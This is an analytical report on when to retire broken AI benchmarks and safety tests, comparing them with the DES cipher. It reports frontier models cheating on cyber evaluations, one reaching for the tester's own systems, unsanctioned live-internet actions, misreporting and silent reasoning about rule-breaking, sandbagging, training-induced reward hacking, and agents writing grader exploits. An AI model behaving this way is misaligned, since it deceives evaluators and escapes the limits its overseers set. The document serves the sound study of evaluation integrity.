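Evaluation awareness could also cause false alarms. A model that correctly suspects it is in a simulation may break a rule because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Testers would then record behaviour that the model might avoid in real work. But a model can be wrong about being in a simulation, so its suspicion does little to excuse breaking the rule.

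### Rule-breaking in AISI's cyber tests

On 21 July 2026 AISI published the results of a search for cheating in its own cyber tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network, within set rules, and find a hidden string of characters. Nobody had told the models to cheat, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines much as CAISI does, as taking a shortcut outside the task or its rules, regardless of motive.

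All five models tried to game the test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) puts the rate of attempts at 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, or roughly 67 and 37 runs. Many of these attempts may have failed. The rates are lower bounds, because AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor that it had tuned to avoid false accusations and that probably missed some.

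The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which led AISI to suspect that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. In the experiment with impossible tasks that NIST described, however, more capable models generally did cheat more. In one AISI test that was impossible because of a setup error, a model tried to reach AISI's own systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

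Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They called their actions wrong less than half the time, and sometimes they admitted an action but said it was allowed, perhaps sincerely. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either. Often a model wrote nothing about the cheating step, and sometimes it considered whether the step would be cheating and then went ahead. If models don't reliably write about breaking rules, there is little reason to expect them to reliably write about recognising a test.

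Successful cheating on a cyber test causes a false alarm about capability, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, as far as it knows, cheating has not inflated any of them. But it reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating is also evidence about a model's behaviour, even though the test wasn't designed to measure that. This evidence may be more informative than the results of a purpose-made honesty test, because a cyber test would contain fewer signs that the model's alignment was being tested.

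A week later, the same kind of test went more seriously wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. By design, the agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

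Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic says these actions "impacted real people and organizations", which is slightly stronger than AISI's wording, although an action can affect people without doing lasting damage. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

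This change makes sense, but it may make tests less realistic. One way to reduce evaluation awareness is to make a test more like real work, which often includes the internet. A sealed test is safer for bystanders but probably easier for a model to recognise. Testers of dangerous models may have to accept some loss of realism and allow for it when they interpret a good result.

### METR on Anthropic's risk report

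The August risk report shows how much a developer relies on such tests. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. It argued that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The second claim rests partly on Anthropic's experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad models.

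Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

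METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and none of their conclusions changed. A reviewer under those terms has more reason to soften criticism than to invent it, so the doubts are probably sincere.

It is reasonable to trust evidence of limited capability more than evidence of good alignment. A model can behave well in a test for the wrong reasons, and the transcript may look the same as if it had the right ones. To hide its capabilities, a model would have to underperform on many different tests and in the everyday work that its developer and customers see. That is a much bigger deception, though Taylor's results show that underperforming on a few chosen tests is feasible.

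This kind of reassurance also weakens with each new model. If METR's confidence comes mostly from what the models can't do, METR will lose it as they gain those abilities, unless the evidence about alignment improves. There are signs of this in the same risk report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November after METR had received extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

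### A broken test with no successor

After DES was broken, its users could move to Triple DES. A developer that learns a safety test no longer works may have no such replacement, and it usually has a model waiting for release. It can rely on other evidence, give the test result less weight, or delay the release.

In June 2026, METR had to rely on other evidence because its tests were too easy, though not broken. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well for that, and METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR instead used the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

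That was a sensible judgement, but it had weaknesses that a working test wouldn't have had. A trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it, and some of the evidence came from the company that wanted to release the model. Reviewers can find such evidence inadequate, as METR (2026) had in May when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The more a developer relies on its own records in place of a test, the more outsiders need to see those records.

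Discounting the result means treating a pass as weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. A sound test passes 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones, so a pass lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If half of all dangerous models would sandbag, and sandbaggers pass as often as safe models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5.5%, nearly ten times the figure for the sound test. If every dangerous model would sandbag, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

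A fail is still informative, however, because in the middle case it would raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 53%. So there is a good argument for retiring a test that sandbagging can defeat only as evidence in favour of release, and still running it to detect danger. The reverse would apply to WMDP, whose shortcuts make high scores less alarming but don't affect how low scores should be read.

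Fully discounting a pass means acting as if the model might be dangerous. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. This works when safeguards for a dangerous model exist and the developer can accept the burden of applying them to a model that may not need them. It is less useful against misalignment, because METR's reviewers doubted the safeguards as well as the tests.

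If the other evidence is thin and the safeguards are doubtful, the remaining option is delay, which developers have become less willing to promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company has far more influence on the rest of the industry's safety practices if it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also cited costly steps in the company's favour, including the delay of Mythos.

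Amodei's argument is strongest when rivals are about to release models with the same abilities, because one company's delay then does little to reduce the danger, and the company may lose some of its influence. The argument is much weaker when the model is well ahead of the others, or when the worry is that this particular model is misaligned. In those cases the developer's own release creates most of the risk, and a few months spent building a better test could prevent it.

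## The argument for a demonstration trigger, premise by premise

The DES story suggests an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users who have reasons to keep a standard ignore theoretical attacks on it.
2. A public break moves them, because nobody can deny the flaw any longer and everyone knows that everyone else knows about it.
3. AI evaluations have the same inertia.
4. Acting on demonstrations avoids false alarms.
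5. Therefore, a demonstration break should trigger retirement.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that using a broken evaluation does more harm than giving it up. That was easy to accept for DES by 1999, when Triple DES was available, but it is less obvious for a benchmark with a bug in its scorer.

### Theoretical attacks and the people who ignore them

When EFF announced its machine, it cited a December 1997 count of 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products that used DES, between a third and half of the market. By then the theoretical attack was about twenty years old. The makers of those products had a good reason to stay with DES, since each customer's equipment had to work with everybody else's.

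But some organisations do act on theory. NIST began retiring SHA-1 years before anyone had produced a collision, and governments have set dates for replacing RSA although nobody can yet break it. In AI, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of an audit, without waiting for an exploit.

A supporter could reply that these organisations employ specialists, and that the browser makers who dropped SHA-1 had already seen the MD5 forgery. That's fair, but it narrows the premise to a claim about ordinary users, who rarely act on theory unless somebody with power over them does. The narrower version seems true, but it weakens the case for waiting for a demonstration, because the organisations best placed to retire a standard can act without one.

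### What a public break adds

Suppose ten companies quote the same coding benchmark and each privately suspects it is gameable. Each would drop it if the others did, but a company that drops it alone looks as if it's hiding a bad score. A convincing memo sent separately to all ten changes little, because no company knows whether the others have read or believed it. After a public break, a salesperson who quotes the score has to assume that the buyer has heard about the break, and that rivals are assuming the same.

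Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it helps people who all want to move do so at the same time. EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, made a related point to companies in 1998: "If a small nonprofit can crack DES, your competitors can too." The demonstration also made it harder to deny that DES was weak. NIST called DES adequate after the volunteers' search in 1997 but withdrew its general support after EFF's search.

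Common knowledge of a flaw isn't enough to make labs drop a test, though. Labs launching models in 2026 kept reporting SWE-bench scores, with footnotes about memorisation. These footnotes are a fairly good sign that everyone knew that everyone else knew about the flaw. Each lab also has to expect the others to drop the test, and it needs another test to move to.

AI companies can also dismiss a demonstration more easily than DES vendors could. A company can say that its own model earned its score without cheating, and given the low rates of cheating in CAISI's records, it will often be right. Vendors of single DES couldn't claim a similar exception, because EFF's machine worked on everybody's messages. A demonstration may therefore persuade people more when it matches what the systems they are testing do, as when Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because models had copied solutions.

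### Inertia and late starts

Benchmark users have some of the same reasons to keep using a flawed standard that DES users had. They want to compare this year's scores with last year's, and many don't know about the flaws. In a 2025 talk, Kang said that even leading labs and billion-dollar companies miss errors in agent benchmarks, and that these errors now influence important policy decisions.

Switching evaluations is still much easier than replacing DES was. Two banks that exchange encrypted messages have to change ciphers together, but a lab can run a new benchmark next week without asking anyone. Inertia is probably strongest where a contract, a regulation or a company's safety policy names a particular test, because somebody has to change the text. The premise is only partly true for an ordinary leaderboard.

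Another objection is that replacement takes years, so waiting for a public break to start work leaves too little time. NIST began work on AES before anyone had publicly broken DES, and AES still took almost five years. A good benchmark takes less time to build, but METR ran short of hard tasks while a developer was waiting to launch a model, and some safety tests have no replacement.

The best reply is to use different triggers for retiring a test and for starting work on its successor. Maintainers could begin the successor when they release the original, since few benchmarks stay useful for long, and switch to it when someone publicly breaks the original. A demonstration would still trigger retirement, but defenders of the trigger would have to accept that building the successor, which takes longer, shouldn't wait for one.

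### False alarms and silent attackers

A break that anyone can rerun leaves little doubt that the flaw exists. Criticism on paper is less reliable, and a maintainer who retired a benchmark after every complaint would soon have none left. The auditing tool BenchJack listed far more flaws than it confirmed by experiment. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a similar tool, BenchGuard, in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* and say that experts still need to judge its findings.

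But a flaw can be real without having done much damage. If only a few scores in a thousand are false, retiring the benchmark is still an overreaction. A demonstration shows that the flaw exists, but not how many scores are false, and users care mostly about the scores.

Waiting for a demonstration also means missing attacks that nobody announces. A spy who could read DES traffic would have lost the advantage by publishing, and a developer who games a benchmark benefits only while others believe the score. The lack of a public break is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound.

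Suppose half of all benchmarks are seriously gameable and outsiders publicly break one in five of those each year. A benchmark that gets through the year without a public break still has a 44% chance of being gameable, down only slightly from 50%. If instead an audit that would catch nine in ten gameable benchmarks finds nothing, the chance falls from 50% to about 9%. An audit that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence than a year without a public break, and an organisation that wants this evidence can commission the audit itself.

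### Breaks paid for by rivals

A rule that retires every broken benchmark would let companies get rid of the ones they do badly on. Suppose ten benchmarks are equally easy to break and a company leads on five of them. It hires contractors to break the other five, and they do so honestly and publish their code. Once those five are retired, the company looks like the clear leader because it leads on all the benchmarks that remain.

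The usual reply, that motives don't affect the result, is less convincing when an interested party chooses which of many benchmarks to attack. It was a good answer for DES because there was one standard, and its flaw affected every user equally. RSA sold competing ciphers and EFF wanted to change government policy, yet the key they found was correct.

Whoever reports a break should at least say who paid for it. More usefully, the people who run an index could audit all its benchmarks in the same way before removing the broken one. Critics suspected that OpenAI disowned SWE-bench Pro because a rival had just overtaken it on that benchmark. That suspicion would have been easier to settle if OpenAI had published equally thorough audits of the benchmarks where it led.

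### When almost everything breaks

EFF spent $210,000 to break one cipher. Audits of AI benchmarks now cost so little that nearly every benchmark may soon be publicly broken, a problem that did not arise in the 1998 argument.

BenchGuard gives a rough idea of what an audit costs. It compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and reports contradictions between them. Tu and colleagues audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks with five models for less than $15, and together the models found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified independently. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that its developers then confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped to check the tasks. In one case, the instructions named a different data file from the one in the reference solution. Faults like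 that mainly penalise good work, so finding them doesn't count as a break.

Working attacks are also becoming cheap. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild the grading of 180 tasks from two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. In the process, the agents wrote 429 task-specific attacks, and the benchmarks' original graders accepted 230 of them. The median cost was about $10 a task, including rebuilding the grader. Wang and colleagues also offer BenchJack as a single file of instructions that an ordinary coding agent can load.

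For now, safeguards in commercial models make it harder to demonstrate an attack on a grader. When Houlamy and colleagues told a Claude model to attack the original graders, its safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. The refusals hinder honest auditors as well as cheats, but a determined cheat may be able to avoid them by using an open-weight model.

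If almost every benchmark can be broken, a "retire when broken" rule does not help anyone choose between them. The rule would retire all ten benchmarks that BenchJack attacked, including WebArena and OSWorld, whose repairs held. EFF's machine was more informative because it broke single DES but could not break Triple DES, so users could see which was safer.

Common knowledge that a benchmark is broken also has less effect when benchmarks are easy to break. A company that quotes a broken benchmark looks bad if sound ones are available, but much less so if everyone knows that all benchmarks are broken.

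### Cost, reach and repair

A more useful trigger would take account of how much the break cost, how many tasks it affected and whether a repair holds.

Cryptographers rate ciphers by how much work it takes to break them. Benchmarks could be rated similarly, by the auditing budget at which somebody first got a near-perfect score without solving the tasks. A benchmark gamed in a $50 audit is less secure than one that several teams have spent $50,000 trying and failing to game. The rating would need a date, since better models make the same audit cheaper, and researchers would have to report their costs more often than they do now.

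The share of tasks affected is easier to measure. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. If a flaw affects one task in a 500-task benchmark, it can add at most 0.2 percentage points to a score, and the maintainers can delete the task. If it affects all 500, a high score may mean nothing. Between these extremes, it makes sense to compare the possible gain with the gap between systems. A flaw in 5% of the tasks hardly matters if the leader is 20 points ahead, but it could easily reverse the ranking if the lead is two points.

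The objection that repairing a benchmark may be enough is strong when the repair lasts. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal for deciding when to withdraw benchmarks, allows partial deprecation, or "upgrading". The difficult cases are benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, where the agent and the grader shared an environment.

Even this kind of flaw may not require a new benchmark. Houlamy's team built SplitBench, a grading system that keeps the original instructions and tests but separates running an agent's work from judging it. SplitBench copies the finished work into a fresh environment and runs it on the test inputs. A separate program outside that environment holds the expected answers and compares them with the outputs. Code that takes over the test environment still can't read the answers or mark its own work as correct.

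The team converted 180 of the two benchmarks' 202 tasks. On ordinary attempts, the new and old graders agreed 98.7% of the time, so the conversion barely changed what the tasks measured. SplitBench accepted none of the 429 attacks.

SplitBench did worse in a tougher trial, where an attacking model that could read the grading code, but not the answers, passed 42 of 168 completed attempts without solving the task. None of these passes exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, and 33 were possible because the original tests were too loose. Across all the attacks on SplitBench, the team found loose tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks. Separating the grader therefore removed the flaws that affected the whole benchmark but left many ordinary bugs that have to be fixed task by task.

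These considerations suggest different responses to different breaks:

| What the audit finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a few tasks | Fix or remove them and recalculate the scores |
| A cheap break of most tasks, but a new audit can't break the repaired version | Suspend new scores until the repair is out, then continue |
| A cheap break of most tasks, and new attacks defeat each repair | Rebuild the grading or retire the benchmark |
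| A break that costs more than solving the tasks honestly | Publish it, review transcripts and keep the benchmark |

But a graded rule is harder to apply than a simple one. A demonstration is appealing partly because it ends an argument, whereas under a graded rule people with a stake in the benchmark can still argue about whether a repair has held. Maintainers could limit these disputes by publishing their thresholds when they release the benchmark, before anyone knows whom a break would embarrass.

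### Teaching the models to cheat

EFF's published design could only help people who wanted to build a DES cracker, but a published attack on an AI benchmark may end up in the training data of models later tested on it. That could give a model a usable trick or make it more likely to cheat in general.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested the second possibility. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large collections of fictional documents, one in which Claude always games its reward when it can, and one in which it never does and tries to follow the user's intent. The collections discuss reward hacking about equally often and contain no worked examples of it. The team continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other, then tested their behaviour.

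Most of the tests were requests that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. A model cheated if, for instance, it played down reported faults. Another test gave models simple programming problems and showed them the grading code, which had a known weakness.

| Model and test | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
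|---|---|---|---|
| XL, everyday requests | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, everyday requests | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, attempts to tamper with grading code | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The documents roughly doubled cheating in the two most capable models, although a model labelled L showed no increase and the team couldn't explain why. The tampering figures come from versions of Haiku that had also been briefly trained in how to format answers. Tampering is closer to what happens on a coding benchmark, and it remained very rare. After further, more realistic training, it fell to zero or to a rate the team couldn't distinguish from zero. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance.

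The experiment by Hu and colleagues is fairly weak evidence against publishing exploits. The documents in which Claude cheats totaled 149.9 million tokens (word fragments), and the models were trained on them three times at the end of pretraining. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. An exploit report of 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, would have to appear more than a thousand times to match that. The documents also said that Claude always cheats, which is a stronger message than a report that somebody found a bug. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and say it doesn't indicate an immediate safety concern for current models.

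Later studies disagree about how long such effects last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in fictional scenarios. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%. The added documents made no difference on questions from sources they didn't cover, and after further training the model that had seen them did better than one that hadn't.

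OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used some of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. After reasoning training, the model behaved no worse overall on a set of agent tests that included impossible coding tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

The more worrying result comes from an additional experiment in which Hu's team later trained models on tasks that reward cheating. All the models cheated more, but the ones that had read about Claude cheating were much more likely to reason explicitly about maximising reward.

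Jose and Stastny (2026) found something similar in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses, and then on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model learned to cheat faster and more reliably than one trained without the documents, and afterwards it behaved worse on tests of blackmail and framing a colleague. They had hoped the documents would limit that kind of harm. However, the documents both explained the hacks and presented them favourably, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

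Giving a model a usable trick is a more direct risk, but publication may add little to that risk. Wang and colleagues report that, before BenchJack existed, METR observed two 2025 models cheating without prompting in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Capable models evidently find many tricks on their own. A published exploit probably matters most when it is hard to discover and works on other tests that use the same grading software.

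### Full publication or private notice

Software security researchers often tell the maintainer about a flaw first, agree on a deadline and publish afterwards. AI has no equally settled practice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The survey found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect several models.

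Longpre and colleagues' proposed system, also called FLARE-AI, lets a reporter fill in one form and send it to many developers, security agencies and incident databases. They warn that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers, and their system doesn't store reports centrally. FLARE-AI is mainly for AI systems in use, so a broken scorer is an awkward fit. Still, sending one report to many recipients would suit benchmarks well, because people keep running old copies after the maintainers repair the original.

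Maintainers may ignore a private report of a flaw. A critic of SWE-bench Pro said its maintainers had ignored one about unsolvable tasks. While a report stays private, buyers also keep trusting the scores, and the flaw doesn't become common knowledge, which might help people stop using the evaluation. John Gilmore defended EFF's decision to publish on similar grounds, arguing that private researchers had to do the work and release it when the government wouldn't reveal the facts.

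Full publication also has risks, since cheats can copy the code at once and models may later train on it. These risks are greatest for safety evaluations, where the attack could help a dangerous model pass. *consider keeping your threat models private*, an Effective Altruism Forum post responding to Hu's study, advises restraint about highly novel or catastrophic threats and openness about the rest. By that standard, people should publish most attacks on coding benchmarks and withhold some attacks on safety tests.

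A researcher can warn users without giving cheats the method. The researcher could immediately publish the score, the cost and the share of tasks affected, and send the working attack to the maintainers and an independent tester. The tester would confirm the result, and the researcher would publish the code after a repair or a fixed deadline. The MD5 team did something similar when it announced its forged certificate authority but withheld the key details for about two months. An early warning is also more useful for a benchmark than for most software, because readers can stop relying on a score the same day without installing anything.

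For safety tests, the deadline may need to be longer, or the code may have to stay with testers permanently. That would make the break harder for the public to check, so the independent tester shouldn't work for the developer or the person who found the flaw.

Better benchmark design would make the choice matter less. SplitBench's grading code can be public, as the design of DES was, because only the expected answers and a random seed have to stay secret. If explaining how a benchmark's scorer works is enough to make the benchmark worthless, secrecy will protect it only until the next auditor examines it.

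### Which premises survive

The premises about common knowledge and inertia only partly support treating a break as sufficient for retirement. A public break can help users leave a test together, particularly when it resembles what real systems do and another test is available. The premise about false alarms holds only for whether the flaw exists, so a break is enough to justify suspending scores that nobody has checked. To justify retirement, the break should also require few resources, affect most of the tasks and keep working after serious attempts at repair.

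The premises give much less support to the view that a break is necessary. Users ignore theoretical attacks, which explains why they wait but doesn't show that they should. Their slowness to move is a reason to start earlier. The premise about false alarms was the best argument for waiting, but it was more convincing when checking a theoretical attack meant building a $210,000 machine. An organisation that relies on a benchmark can now often test a claimed weakness itself for much less, so it has little reason to wait for an outsider to do so in public.

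## Other triggers for retirement compared

If maintainers shouldn't wait for an outsider to break an evaluation, they need another trigger for retiring it. The main candidates are a list of agreed faults, a measure of saturation, an expiry date, a limit on errors, an attack test before release, and a standing prize for a break. Several of these would have triggered the retirement of both DES and SWE-bench Verified earlier than a public demonstration, but some can't detect a gameable scorer.

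### Seven agreed faults

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, a workshop paper from July 2025, Ayrton San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for withdrawing a benchmark:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, as when a model does well at spotting anomalies by calling everything normal
- a high rate of errors in the answer key
- tasks that no longer matter
- assumptions that no longer hold
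- changes over time in what words or labels mean

San Joaquin's team does not include an exploitable scorer in its list of criteria. Statistical bias is the closest criterion, since it also lets a model score well without the ability being tested. But that bias comes from the mix of questions, while most of BenchJack's attacks exploited the scoring software. The team expects others to add criteria, so an exploitable scorer would be easy to add.

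The procedure is more detailed than the criteria. Whoever withdraws a benchmark publishes a report and then notifies users. The report gives the reasons, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read old scores. Partial deprecation removes or corrects the bad tasks, and full deprecation ends all use except for purposes such as research on benchmarks. The benchmark's makers can appeal and propose a partial deprecation instead. If they have run out of money or don't reply, a government agency or industry group can act without them. In one imagined case, a safety institute immediately withdraws a test about making controlled chemicals because the matter is urgent, and hears the appeal from the test's makers afterwards.

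The proposal sets no thresholds, so its seven grounds can justify either keeping a benchmark or dropping it. San Joaquin's team compares the criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. One of the team's sample reports describes real faults in the original SWE-bench, gives a fictional withdrawal date of November 2025, and refers users to SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of Verified's tasks, so one of the seven grounds arguably applied to the replacement too.

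### A number for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues do provide a number, an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions, then:

error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp[−((s₁ − s₅) / error)²]

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 reached 0.7 and 14 of those reached 0.9.

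The top five scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, for example. The estimated error was 3.4 points, and the index came to 0.92. To calculate the error, Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of n, the number of problems, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't distort the comparison. The usual formula for random error divides by n itself. With that formula, the error for MATH-500 drops to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as low. A rule that retired benchmarks at an index of 0.7 would therefore drop MATH-500 if the error were calculated with the square root but keep it if the error were calculated with n, even though the scores are the same.

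In the study's own checks, changing this setting left the ranking of the 60 benchmarks fairly stable, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index therefore looks useful for choosing which benchmarks to review first, but too sensitive to this setting to be an automatic trigger for retirement.

A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of questions comes partly from the formula for the saturation index, because more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower index. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

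Saturation is also a poor guide to gaming. TruthfulQA's saturation index was a moderate 0.55, although its answer options contain shortcuts. LiveBench, which is updated regularly to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 while its leading models scored about 79%, so a strict saturation rule would have retired it before any model had mastered it. A developer could also trigger the rule deliberately by entering five nearly identical models that take the top five places.

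### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date needs no evidence, and nobody can accuse the maintainers of choosing it to hurt a particular company. But the right term is hard to choose. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. A five-year term would therefore keep many benchmarks in use after they had saturated and retire many others that could still distinguish between the best models.

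Coding benchmarks probably need much shorter terms. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that benchmarks used to last years and now last months. They cite advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Top scores on SWE-bench Pro started well above that range and rose so fast that even a one-year term would have been too long.

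The default when nobody acts on the date also matters. DES survived three of its five-year reviews. Under an expiry rule, it would have lapsed unless somebody made a case for renewing it, so its supporters would have had to defend its 56-bit key in 1982. They might well have won, since DES had no successor. An expiry date is therefore only credible if somebody is working on a replacement.

### A limit on errors

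Under an error limit, auditors check a benchmark's tasks, and the maintainers retire it if too many are faulty. The limit should apply to each part of a benchmark separately, because one part can be much worse than the whole. *Deprecating Benchmarks* cites an audit of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but in only 6.49% of questions overall. A 10% limit on the whole benchmark would have kept MMLU in use, but anyone using the virology part to judge biological risk should have stopped.

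A sensible limit on faulty tasks also depends on how well models score. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. When the best model scored 80.9%, it failed about 95 tasks, and the 82 faulty ones could account for most of those failures. If the best model had scored 30%, it would have failed 350 tasks, and the same faults would have mattered much less. A limit based on the number of tasks the best models fail would therefore be better than one based on the size of the benchmark.

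A small audit can't settle whether a benchmark should be retired if its share of faulty tasks is close to the limit. When auditors find 16 faulty tasks in a random sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%. Auditors also disagree about what counts as a fault. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro put the share of broken tasks at 27.4% and 34.1%, so a 30% limit would have retired the benchmark under only one of them. A benchmark with no faulty tasks could also still have a scorer that anyone can fool.

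### Attacking the test before release

Somebody has to try to game a scorer to detect whether it is gameable. Wang and colleagues turned what they learned about such flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Most of the questions are about design, such as whether scoring happens outside the agent's environment or whether the agent can reach the reference answers. The last two call for a hostile review of the scoring code and an attack on the evaluation from start to finish.

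The checklist includes running an agent that returns empty replies on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. This test would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks before release. The right fix for those tasks would be to require the agent to explain its refusal.

The checklist has no pass mark, which is understandable because its items differ greatly in importance. A scorer that shares the agent's environment can ruin a whole benchmark, while careless handling of commas in numbers might affect three tasks. But a designer who answers "no" to four questions still has to decide whether to release the benchmark.

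Passing the attack test once is also not enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0's makers tested it for exploits before release, but BenchJack later passed all 89 of its tasks. Maintainers should therefore repeat the test, perhaps whenever a new generation of models appears, and publish the method and budget so that others can judge how serious the attempt was. Repeating the test makes it a trigger for retirement that finds the same flaws as a public demonstration without depending on an outsider to take an interest.

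### A standing prize

RSA's challenges suggest how maintainers could attract outsiders. The $10,000 prize covered less than a twentieth of EFF's budget, so money was almost certainly not EFF's main reason for entering. The contest contributed more by offering a fixed public target and a result that anyone could check.

For an AI benchmark, the maintainers could host the official scorer and pay the first person to score, say, 50% with a program that lacks the ability being tested. Judging whether a program lacks that ability is harder than checking a DES key, so entrants would have to submit their code to an independent panel. A second, larger prize could go to anyone who breaks the repaired version. The prizes needn't be huge, since an attempt on a 500-task benchmark would cost about $5,000 at the $10 a task that Houlamy and colleagues reported for rebuilding and attacking graders.

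An unclaimed prize means little unless people have tried to win it, so the sponsor should publish the number of serious attempts. A $10,000 prize is also unlikely to persuade a cheating company to reveal its method, because a high score in a product launch may be worth far more. The prize would mostly attract researchers, who might find the same trick and make it useless to the company.

### When each rule would have fired

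The table below applies the rules to DES and SWE-bench Verified. It assumes a five-year term for the cipher, a one-year term for the benchmark and an error limit of 15% of all tasks.

| Rule | DES, adopted in 1977 | SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack test before release | September 1976, if NBS had accepted its critics' estimate | August 2024, if somebody had run a test as good as BenchJack |
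| Agreed faults | No answer | Some time between August 2024, when OpenAI warned of contamination, and February 2026, when it published evidence |
| Saturation | No answer, because a cipher has no scores | No dated answer |
| Expiry date | 1982 | August 2025 |
| Error limit | No answer | 23 February 2026 |
| Standing prize | June 1997, five months after RSA offered one | No answer |
| Public demonstration | July 1998, by EFF | May 2026, by BenchJack |

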